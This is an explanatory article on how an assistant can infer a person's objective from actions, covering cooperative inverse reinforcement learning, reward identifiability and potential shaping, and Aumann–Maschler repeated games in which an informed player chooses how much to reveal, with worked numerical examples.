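# How much an assistant can learn of a person's values from actions alone

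## A person who knows the objective and an assistant who watches

In game theory, a game with one informed player is one in which only that player knows a fact that affects everyone's payoffs. When a person works with an assistant, that fact is usually what the person wants, so the person is the informed player. The assistant, which may be a robot, a program or a new colleague, is the uninformed player. In the simplest case, it can learn what the person wants only from the person's actions. What the person wants is called the objective, written θ (theta), and it takes one value from a set of possibilities that both players know.

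A person may act the same way under two quite different objectives, so the assistant may not be able to identify the objective just by watching closely. The person may also deliberately act differently to hint at their objective or, if they and the assistant are rivals, try to hide it. What an action shows about θ therefore depends on why the person chose it, which depends in turn on what they expect the assistant to infer from it. Because of this circularity, the subject belongs to game theory as well as to statistics.

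### Where the two literatures come from

The older literature began with a set of arms control reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, wrote for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, dated 1966 to 1968. Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values*, writes that they wanted a framework for repeated disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side had to care about what its moves revealed. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, traces their model to two theories that were then new, the theory of repeated games and John Harsanyi's theory of games whose players are unsure which game they are playing. The reports were hard to obtain until Aumann and Maschler published them as a book in 1995. Economists meanwhile studied a one-round relative,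 the signalling game. The standard example, which Kreps and Sobel (1994) also use in *Signalling*, is the owner of a sound used car who offers a warranty because the buyer cannot see the car's quality.

The assistance game came half a century later, from machine learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, normally by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or close to it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with using this method to build helpful machines. A robot that learns by watching that someone wants coffee should not end up wanting coffee itself. And a person who knows that the robot is learning has reason to slow down, explain and show it things, none of which looks like optimal coffee-making. They therefore modelled the person and the robot as players in a game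 with the same payoff. Fern and colleagues had already modelled a helper who does not know the goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment, so the person had no incentive to teach. The 2016 paper called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, and other recent authors use the term assistance games.

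The two literatures study games with a similar structure, but the informed player's motives differ. Aumann and Maschler's informed player mostly faces an opponent, and may do better by ignoring what they know than by revealing it through their actions. The person in an assistance game has no such reason to hide what they know, so results from one literature need to be checked before they are applied to the other.

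### One round, step by step

In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Chance draws θ from the prior, the probabilities that the assistant gives to each objective before play. Both players know the prior.
2. The person sees θ and chooses an action.
3. The assistant sees the action but not θ, revises its probabilities and chooses an action of its own. The revised probabilities are its belief.
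4. The payoffs follow from θ and the two actions.

Play can end there or return to step 2 any number of times with the same θ. In some versions, it returns to step 1 and θ changes.

In a small game, a person has one of two equally likely objectives, which the assistant doesn't know. The person does the first half of a job by method a, worth 4, or method a′, worth 3, whichever the objective. The assistant sees which method the person used and then picks one of two follow-ups, which is worth ζ (zeta, a positive number) if it fits the objective and nothing if it does not. Both players receive the sum, so method a with the right follow-up gives each of them 4 + ζ. For example, the person might gather figures by a quick or a slow method, and the assistant might then write them up for one of two audiences. The game simplifies a payoff table in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota,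 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022), where the sender has a third action, worth 0, and the hidden fact is a message that the receiver must guess. Since the payoffs don't tie either method to either objective, a method can indicate the objective only if the players give it that meaning.

Suppose, then, that a person with the first objective uses method a three times in four, and a person with the second objective uses it one time in four. The assistant sees a. Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

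P(θ | a) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) / P(a)

where P(a) is the overall probability of seeing a, added up over all the objectives. For the first objective this comes to (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4), which is 3/4. Had the assistant seen a′, its belief in the first objective would have fallen to 1/4. The two actions are equally likely overall, so the average of the two possible beliefs is 1/2, exactly where the assistant began. This holds in general: when θ is fixed, the expected belief after an observation equals the belief before it.

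Renault's survey *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, which shares its title with Aumann and Maschler's book, gives an example with the same numbers. The informed player randomises once, before the first round, and then repeats the resulting action forever. The observer's belief moves to 3/4 or 1/4 after the first round and stays there, however long the game lasts. If the player instead randomised afresh each round with the same probabilities, seeing *a* twice would move the belief to 9/10. The observer learns from further rounds only if the later actions still depend on θ once the earlier ones are known.

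To apply Bayes' rule, the assistant also needs to know P(a | θ), how the person would behave under each objective, which it cannot see. Renault notes that the uninformed player must know the other player's strategy to compute the belief at all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make the same point about assistance games, where the meaning of one action depends on the person's whole plan. An assistant that assumes the wrong plan can apply the rule correctly and still be misled. For example, if it swapped the two probabilities above, seeing a would lower its belief in the first objective to 1/4.

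### What a strategy gives away

Such a plan is called a strategy, or policy. The person's strategy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each objective. The assistant's strategy assigns a response to each action it might see. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. Kreps and Sobel spell out what this requires in a signalling game. Under each objective, the person uses only actions that do best given how the assistant will respond. The assistant gives the best response for its belief, which it gets by applying Bayes' rule to the person's actual strategy. Equilibrium thus supplies the missing input by assuming that the assistant has the person's strategy right. It doesn't explain how the assistant came to have it right, which is often the hard part in practice. If no objective ever leads to some action a, then P(a) is zero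 and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the assistant should believe on seeing it. Different assumptions about that belief can support different equilibria, and many signalling games have several.

Strategies differ in how much they reveal. In a separating strategy, each objective leads to a different action, as when the person uses a for the first objective and a′ for the second. In a pooling strategy, several objectives lead to the same action, so the assistant cannot tell them apart; a person who always uses a pools both objectives. With three or more objectives, pooling can also be partial, as when two objectives share an action and the third has its own. Play is non-revealing when its probabilities are the same under every objective, so that the assistant's belief never changes. Always choosing a is non-revealing, and so is tossing a coin between a and a′ regardless of θ. The three-to-one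 leaning in the example falls between separating and non-revealing play, because the assistant's belief changes but never reaches certainty.

All this assumes that the assistant sees actions exactly. Sorin points out that when the assistant sees them only coarsely, a person can use their information without revealing it, by acting on θ in ways that do not show up in the assistant's signals.

Entropy puts a number on the uncertainty. Sokota and colleagues define it as minus the expected logarithm of the probability, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

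H = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ)

Two equally likely objectives have an entropy of 1 bit and eight have 3 bits, which matches the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single one out. Entropy is lower when the probabilities are uneven. A belief of 3/4 against 1/4 has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, so the person's leaning towards one method gave the assistant about 0.19 bits of information. A separating strategy would have given it the full bit, and non-revealing play would have given it none. One choice among m actions can carry at most log₂ m bits, so a person with two methods cannot separate eight objectives in a single round and needs at least three rounds.

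Bits measure how much the assistant has learned, not how useful that information is. Those 0.19 bits raise the chance of picking the right follow-up from one half to three quarters, but in another game the same amount might not change any decision.

### The assistance game defined

The formal definition extends the one-round game to a world that changes as the players act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the game as

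M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible objectives. R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the payoff, a single number that goes to both players. P₀ is the prior over starting states and objectives together, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight by which each further step of delay shrinks a payoff. Chance draws the starting state and θ once. Both players see the state, and only the human sees θ. The best pair of strategies is the pair that makes the expected value of

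Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)

as large as possible.

In the 2016 version, the players choose at the same time in each step, then see each other's choice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead let the human move first and the robot respond within the same step, as in the two-method game.

The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but their shared payoff gives them reason to do both when that would increase it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot doesn't need to remember the full history, because some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This is why so much of the subject can be described in terms of how beliefs change.

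The best pair of strategies is the one the human and the assistant would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the human learned θ. Because they share a payoff, such a pair is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium is not always the best pair. The two can be stuck in a poor equilibrium that neither can improve alone, and the 2016 paper leaves open how real players, who have not coordinated in advance, would find the good one.

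### Two things "recovering the objective" can mean

An assistant might recover the objective by learning the value of θ, or in the weaker sense of learning enough about θ to act well for the person. An example in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how much these can differ. A person and a robot make office supplies. The weight the person puts on paperclips is θ, a number between 0 and 1, and the rest goes on staples. Every value of θ is equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher.

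A robot that sees two staples knows only that θ lies in the lowest third of its range. With no more observations to come, it does best to act as though θ were the average of the values still possible, which is 1/6, and so to make 90 staples. Making 90 staples is the right choice for every θ below 4/9, so the robot loses nothing by not knowing θ exactly. A robot that sees one of each can do worse because it doesn't know θ. It makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to the person whatever θ is, but if θ were 0.35, 90 staples would have been worth 58.5.

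Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call identifying the reward function the "far stronger" of the two aims. An assistant can't do this from behaviour in a single task, because infinitely many reward functions fit what it observes. If the same task recurs, the assistant can still do perfectly well by copying what it saw. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes no choice in any task. The rest becomes dangerous when the task changes, because two reward functions that led to the same behaviour in the old task may lead to different behaviour in the new one.

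An assistant can calculate whether it knows enough about a person's objective to act on it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, measure a policy by its regret, the difference between its reward and the best policy's reward under the true objective. They choose the policy whose maximum regret, over all objectives not yet ruled out, is smallest. If that maximum is δ, no other policy could do better by more than δ, whichever objective is true. Once δ is small enough, the assistant can stop asking questions, even if it hasn't identified the true objective θ.

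There is a little experimental evidence that a robot can do well at one aim without doing equally well at the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid from demonstrations, with 500 randomly drawn objectives. They scored its regret and used two measures of how far its estimate was from the truth. The three scores agreed only loosely (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.47, where values near 1 would mean that they moved together). This is one simulated domain, and the teaching method under test improved all three scores. Still, low regret is poor evidence that a robot has found θ, and a robot with only a rough estimate of θ may still help well. For most purposes, helping well matters more than identifying θ. Identifying θ is worth the extra effort mainly when the assistant will later do tasks unlike the ones it watched.

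### Features that change the answer

How closely the players' interests align matters most. Their interests are common if both receive the same payoff in every outcome, opposed if one player's gain is the other's loss, and mixed in all other cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a better-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which part of a range the private information falls in. The person with the staples does much the same, though in that case the limit came from having only three actions to choose from.

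The objective may also change during play. In the 2016 assistance game θ is fixed, so evidence about it can build up. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows a different θ in every round, in a sequence fixed before play begins. The person's action in one round may then be no guide to the objective in the next. The assistant can still learn how the person's actions correspond to objectives, so in this model the person's strategy is a simple map from objectives to actions, and the assistant's is a simple map from the person's actions to responses.

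| Model | Interests | θ | Rounds | Does the uninformed player see payoffs during play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann and Maschler's standard game, in Renault | Opposed | Fixed | Many | No |
| Signalling game, in Kreps and Sobel | Any | Drawn once | One | No, play is over |
| Assistance game, in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Common | Fixed | Many | Not used by the robot's strategy |
| Online assistance game, in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Common | May change each round | Many | Yes, for the actions actually taken |

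The value of a revealing action depends on the number of rounds. In a single round, the person has one action to both do the work and inform the assistant. Over many rounds, the person can accept a worse result early on and benefit later from being understood, but an opponent in the assistant's place would have just as long to exploit what it had learned.

The last column matters because an assistant that sees payoffs may owe its knowledge to trial and error. Suppose the person and the assistant repeat the two-method game with θ fixed, and the assistant sees whether its follow-up earned ζ or nothing. After one attempt it knows the objective for certain, even if the person used method a whatever θ was and so revealed nothing. The assistant's success is therefore weak evidence of how much the person's actions disclosed.

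## Check whether different objectives lead to different choices

We assume for now that the person does whatever is best under their objective, regardless of who is watching. If two objectives make the same actions best in every situation the assistant will see, the assistant cannot tell them apart. P(a | θ) is then the same for both, so each observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays at its prior value however many such observations the assistant makes. The assistant's designer can check for this before collecting data by listing the possible objectives and working out what the person would do under each.

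### Three options, six rankings

Suppose a person often travels between two cities by train, coach or plane, and an assistant is going to take over the booking. The objective is a ranking of the three, without ties, so there are six possibilities. One day only the train and the coach are running, and the person takes the train. Three rankings survive:

- train, coach, plane
- train, plane, coach
- plane, train, coach

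Seeing a person choose between the train and the coach doesn't help the assistant work out where they rank the plane, which could still come first, second or last. A hundred more choices between the same two would leave all three rankings possible. A choice between the plane and either of the others would rule out at least one.

| Second pair | The person takes | Rankings still possible |
|---|---|---|
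| Train or plane | Train | train, coach, plane; train, plane, coach |
| Train or plane | Plane | plane, train, coach |
| Coach or plane | Coach | train, coach, plane |
| Coach or plane | Plane | train, plane, coach; plane, train, coach |

Two pairs cannot always settle the ranking, because two either-or choices have only four possible outcomes and there are six rankings. But some pairs are more useful than others. The assistant will know the person's favourite after a choice between train and plane, whichever the person picks, but it may not after a choice between coach and plane.

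Even the full ranking doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Suppose the train is worth 10 to them, the plane 0, and the coach either 9 or 1. The ranking is the same in both cases, so no choice between two certain options can show which value is right. A choice between a guaranteed coach seat and a standby ticket with an even chance of train or plane can, because the person should prefer the coach seat if the coach is worth 9 and the standby ticket if it is worth 1.

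Oddly, a person who makes mistakes can be more informative here than one who never does, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out. In a common model of error, called Boltzmann rationality, the person takes x over y with probability

exp(βG(x)) / (exp(βG(x)) + exp(βG(y)))

where G is what each option is worth and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Mistakes are rarer when they cost more, so their frequency shows how far apart the options are. If β is 1 and the person takes the train three times in four, the train is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the coach. This only works if the person's mistakes really follow the formula, and if the assistant sees enough of them to measure the frequency.

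### Reward functions that behaviour cannot separate

Most of the research concerns tasks with many steps, modeled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is like the assistance game but with only one player, and γ is again the discount factor. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the person's choices. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them either, provided the person can't make the task longer or shorter.

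Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a much larger class. They were studying the extra rewards that engineers add to guide a learning program, some of which had caused well-known bugs. The safe additions, called potential shaping, have the form

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. The potential Φ (phi) can give each state any number, except that it must be zero where the task ends. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

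[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term vanishes as n grows, or when the task ends. Every path from s₀ therefore changes in value by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the best path stays the same.

For example, someone walks from a desk through a corridor to a kitchen, where drinking a coffee gives a reward of 10. With γ at 0.9 and two steps to walk first, the trip is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. We can then shape the rewards by giving the corridor a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of zero. Stepping into the corridor now adds a reward of 4.5, and stepping out of it in either direction adds −5, or −4.5 after one step's discount. The trip is still worth 8.1, and going into the corridor and back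 is still worth nothing. The shaped rewards seem to describe a person who loves entering corridors and hates leaving them, but they lead to the same behaviour as the original rewards.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from positive rescaling, can alter the best behaviour in some environment. In a single environment, though, many more reward functions may fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good.

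A person who makes Boltzmann-like mistakes narrows this down, but not to one answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take a person who trades reward against randomness at a known rate λ. They suppose that the assistant knows exactly how often this person takes each action in each state, written π(a|s). The reward functions that fit are then

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

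where the sum runs over next states s′, T gives their probabilities, and v can be any function of the state. The terms in v are shaping terms, averaged over where the action might lead. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. One unknown per state is left over.

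Recent work has mostly confirmed this limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the shaping result for data of any richness, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite problems to general state and action spaces. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from sequences of choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the problem arises because behaviour depends only on differences between the actions available in a state. One common remedy is a normalisation, a convention that picks one reward function from those that fit. Another is to prefer functions with a simple structure, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement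 Learning* (2025) does. A convention makes the answer unique but gives no reason to think that answer is the person's own objective.

Shaping does no harm as long as the added terms depend on the actual move from s to s′. The function f makes them depend on the state and action instead, using an average over next states from the environment where the assistant watched the person. Suppose that in the coffee example the assistant has recorded 4.5 for walking out when at the desk, and one morning the office door jams. By its records, pushing at the door forever earns 4.5 a step, or 45 in total, which is over five times the value of the coffee trip, even though a person who only wants coffee has no reason to push.

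Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that may depend on the next state. If the observations determine only the average reward over next states, the learned rewards can take any value wherever the outcome probabilities have changed.

### When the assistant doesn't know how the person plans

All of this assumes that the assistant knows how the person turns an objective into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The assistant has to infer both the planner and the reward function. They assume it knows the policy perfectly, so that the argument doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

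If the assistant assumes nothing about how well a person chooses, every reward function fits their actions, because it can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are. A traveller who takes the train over the coach may prefer trains and choose well, or prefer coaches and choose as badly as possible. Offering the traveller more pairs of options doesn't help, since any ranking combined with good choosing predicts the same choices as the reverse ranking combined with bad choosing. Caution doesn't help either, because whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it has not ruled out.

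Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong pairs of planner and reward function, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. One such pair describes a person who wants nothing and follows the policy blindly. Another describes a person who looks one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Either pair can be written as the policy plus a line or two of code, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy it has to produce.

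A sensible account of a human being has to specify more, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what this person will pay for chocolate and for wine. Even if the sensible account were the shortest, negating both the planner and the reward function would give an account of nearly the same length with the opposite objective.

The result about minus signs is a proof, assuming a programming language in which such simple operations are short. The claim that sensible accounts are longer is presented as a conjecture, supported by evidence such as disagreement between people, and between cultures, over what counts as rational. But the result about minus signs is enough to rule out simplicity as a guide, because an assistant that cannot tell an objective from its opposite is useless. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

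It helps to assume something about the person's planning or objective that doesn't come from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. One example is Boltzmann rationality, which rules out the person who always chooses badly. But it is too strong for real people, whose errors are often systematic. If someone makes the same mistake every day, the assistant will take it for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a weaker approach promising, in which the assistant starts with a Boltzmann-rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

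Knowing how the person reasons would also help. In their poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want Bob to win and trust that his confidence means he has the better hand. These objectives are opposites, yet either would lead her to call. An observer could tell which one she has from her reasoning, if they could be sure what each part of it stood for. In practice, they could also tell from a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but only if they already assumed that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

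People regularly judge each other's values from their actions and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. An assistant can use those assumptions, but actions alone can't confirm them, and observing more behaviour won't correct an error in them.

### What narrows the possibilities

Once the assistant has a model of how the person plans, it can learn much more by watching in more than one situation. Cao and colleagues prove that two can be enough. The reward function must be the same in both, while the discount factor or the transition probabilities differ. The person must follow the noisy model above, and the assistant must know the policies, the transitions, the discount factors and λ. Finally, the two situations must be what they call value-distinguishing, which means that the equation

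w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is constant. The marks ˜ refer to the second situation. Under these conditions the observations fix the reward function up to an added constant, unless no reward function fits both.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition more intuitively: identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same function. A second environment where the door is jammed can help, because if the person pushes at the door no more often than they sit still, the recorded 4.5 must be wrong. A different discount factor can also help, since someone with no interest in the future would walk into the corridor only if they liked being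 there. But changing the discount factor gives the assistant no extra information when the person's actions don't affect what happens next.

A pair of situations can meet the condition and still be nearly useless. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are close to having a second solution, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states. In one environment, actions don't affect what happens. In the other, one action in one state raises the chance of one outcome by an amount β, and any β above zero satisfies the formal condition. If the observed people are only approximately optimal, the learned reward can still do very badly in a third environment. A designer therefore needs to know how much the person's choices change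 between situations, not just whether they change.

If the assistant can choose the tasks, it can create useful variation instead of waiting for it. Amin and colleagues assume that the person acts optimally, that the person's own reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1, and that the assistant can add a known bonus or penalty to any state. In each task, the person can stay in a state forever or leave for a reference state worth 0. They stay if their own reward for the state plus the bonus or penalty is above zero.

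Suppose a person's reward for some state is 0.3. With no bonus they stay, so the assistant knows the value is between 0 and 1. They leave when there is a penalty of 0.5 but stay when it is 0.25, so the value must be between 0.25 and 0.5. Each task halves the range, and ten tasks reduce it to about 0.002. One demonstration covers all the states at once, so the number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of states. Because the bonuses have a known size, the method also recovers the scale of the rewards.

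These conditions are generous. When someone else chooses the tasks, Amin and colleagues can limit the number of serious mistakes to order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown reward values and ε is the tolerance. But they can't guarantee that the assistant ever finds the reward function.

An assistant that acts alongside a person can vary the person's situation through its own behaviour. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study an assistant that announces its policy at the start of each episode, after which the person responds. For example, the assistant might decide which doors to unlock in a maze that the person then has to walk through. They prove that if the person responds optimally and the assistant's policies can produce any transition probabilities, then some policy draws a response that fits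 only the true reward function, up to positive rescaling and a constant. That policy depends on the reward function, so the theorem gives the assistant a way to verify a guess in one episode, but not to find the reward function that quickly.

Real assistants rarely have such control, but Kleine Büning and colleagues also give a result that requires less of it. They assume that the person breaks ties at random, and that any wrong reward function that would lead to a bad joint plan also fails to explain some best response the person might make to that plan. Under these conditions, the assistant's average loss falls to zero, even though the assistant may never identify the true reward function.

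In one set of simulations, an assistant opened two doors at a time on a 7 × 7 grid without knowing where three prizes lay. After a few episodes, it did much better than a standard method that used the partner's response to only one policy. With a noisy partner, more walks through the same maze improved the estimate, but walks through new mazes improved it more. The partner was simulated and each test had at most ten runs, so the size of the gain may not carry over to people.

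*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a noisily rational follower who responds to it, and shows that the leader sometimes needs to vary the policy. If the leader always tosses a coin between two moves, the follower reacts only to the average of their consequences. An action worth 2 to the follower after one move and 0 after the other then looks just like an action with those values swapped. The paper proves that in some games, if the leader sticks to any single policy, no method can guarantee a better than even chance of coming within a certain fixed distance of the best result, however many observations it uses.

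Bergerault and colleagues then let the leader choose policies in order to learn from the follower's responses. When the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the leader's shortfall after K observations is at most of order d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the observations halves this bound, and no method can achieve a better rate on the hardest games. The theorem holds even when the follower is an opponent, such as a poacher facing a patrol.

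### Whether the remaining ambiguity matters

Some ambiguity about a person's objective nearly always remains, but it matters only if it changes what the assistant should do. Skalse and colleagues formalise this. Let f(R) be the behaviour that reward function R produces, and g(R) the thing the assistant needs to compute from R, such as its own best policy. Watching is enough if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. In practice, the assistant can work out its best action under each objective that still fits the person's behaviour, and stop watching if the answers agree.

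*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) observes that much of the earlier work could ignore the fact that several reward functions fit the same behaviour, because all of them served the purpose equally well. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. It recommended routes for the same sort of trip it had learned from, so it could tolerate a good deal of ambiguity about the reward function.

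They also describe a harder case, in which Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car ownership under very high taxes to predict what people would do under lower ones. The tax had varied little in the past, so two accounts of what drivers want could lead to the same predictions under the old tax but different ones under the new tax. The prediction therefore depends on the assumptions used to choose between those accounts.

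If the answers disagree, the maximum regret that Regan and Boutilier calculate measures how much the person could lose from a wrong choice, and the disagreement shows which choice to observe next. The traveller's single choice of the train over the coach left three possible rankings of train, coach and plane. If no flights serve the route, the train is the best available option in all three, so the assistant can book it without observing more. If there are flights, one ranking puts the plane first, so the assistant needs to see the traveller choose between train and plane. It needs to know how the coach compares with the plane only if the train might be cancelled.

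## Check whether the person gains from being understood

Until now the person has acted as though nobody were watching. Someone who knows that another player is watching must also consider how that player will use what they learn. The other player may help them, or may charge them a higher price. In the simplest case, the two players have opposed interests. Even then, hiding what they know is only sometimes the informed player's best plan.

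In Aumann and Maschler's standard game, chance picks one of several payoff tables, and only the informed player sees which. The two players use that table in every round. They choose at the same time and see each other's choices, but not the payoffs. The informed player wants the highest average payoff over a long run. If there are two tables, called state A and state B, the opponent's belief can be described by p, the probability of state A.

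### Three games against an opponent

*Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) works through three games of this kind, each starting at p = 1/2. The payoffs below go to the informed player, who picks the row.

| | A, Left | A, Right | B, Left | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a poacher knows which of two woods holds the deer, and a warden can guard one wood each night. In state A, the deer are in the north wood. Top means the poacher goes north, and Left means the warden guards the south. The poacher scores 1 by visiting the wood with the deer while the warden guards the other.

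If there is only one night, the poacher should go where the deer are. The warden has to guess which wood to guard, so the visit is worth 1/2. Over many nights, the same plan fails because the tracks on the first morning show the warden where the deer are, and the poacher gets nothing from then on. If the poacher instead picks a wood by coin toss every night, the tracks don't reveal where the deer are. The poacher is in the right wood half the time, and the warden is elsewhere on half of those nights, so the average is 1/4 per night for as long as the game lasts.

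Aumann and Maschler write u(p) for the value of a single round in which the informed player ignores their information. "Value" here means the average payoff that the informed player can guarantee and that the opponent can hold them to. Since neither player is acting on the state, both in effect face one table, the average of the two weighted by p. In the poaching game that table pays p for Top and Left, 1 − p for Bottom and Right, and nothing otherwise. The poacher is safe if both columns pay the same, so they go north with a probability x that satisfies

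xp = (1 − x)(1 − p)

This gives x = 1 − p and u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at even odds.

Reversing the sign of every payoff gives a different game. A driver has a permit for one of two roads, and an inspector who doesn't know which road it covers can check one road a day. State A means that the permit doesn't cover the first road, Top means taking that road, and Left means that the inspector is on it. A driver caught on the wrong road loses 1. If the driver ignores what they know, u(p) is −p(1 − p). At even odds this is −1/4, because a driver who tosses a coin takes the wrong road half the time and meets the inspector on half of those days. The driver does better by taking the road that the permit covers. The inspector then learns on the first day which road that is, but the driver loses nothing because the inspector can't fine someone who has a permit.

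In the third game, the opponent has three columns.

| | A, Left | A, Middle | A, Right | B, Left | B, Middle | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An opponent who knows the state can avoid any loss by choosing Middle in state A and Left in state B, so the informed player gets 0 by revealing everything. The informed player also gets 0 by revealing nothing. When the two states are equally likely, the opponent loses 2 on average with Left or Middle but nothing on average with Right, because an informed player who chooses a row without regard to the state wins 2 against Right as often as they lose 2.

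The informed player does better by leaving the opponent fairly sure but not certain. At p = 3/4, if the informed player plays Top, the opponent loses on average 3 with Left, 1 with Middle, and 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 with Right, so the opponent loses at least 1. At p = 1/4 the same is true if the informed player plays Bottom. For any p, u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|, so its graph has two peaks of height 1, at 1/4 and 3/4, and falls to 0 between them, at 1/2.

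### Splitting a belief

The informed player begins in the valley and wants to be on the peaks. They can get there by choosing each action with a probability that depends on the state, so that the opponent's belief moves to 3/4 after one action and to 1/4 after the other. Game theorists call this splitting the belief. The only restriction is that the new beliefs must average to the old one.

Renault gives the formula for the probabilities. If the informed player wants action s to occur with overall probability λ(s) and to leave the belief p(θ | s), then in state θ they should choose it with probability

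P(s | θ) = λ(s) × p(θ | s) / p(θ)

which is Bayes' rule turned round. For beliefs of 3/4 and 1/4 to average 1/2, each must occur half the time. In state A, the probability of Top is therefore (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2), which is 3/4, and in state B it is (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2), which is 1/4. The informed player draws once with these probabilities and then plays the resulting row forever.

If the opponent had started at p = 0.4, the same two beliefs would still work, but the opponent would have to hold 3/4 30 per cent of the time and 1/4 70 per cent of the time. The probability of Top would then be 0.3 × 0.75 / 0.4 ≈ 0.56 in state A and 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.125 in state B.

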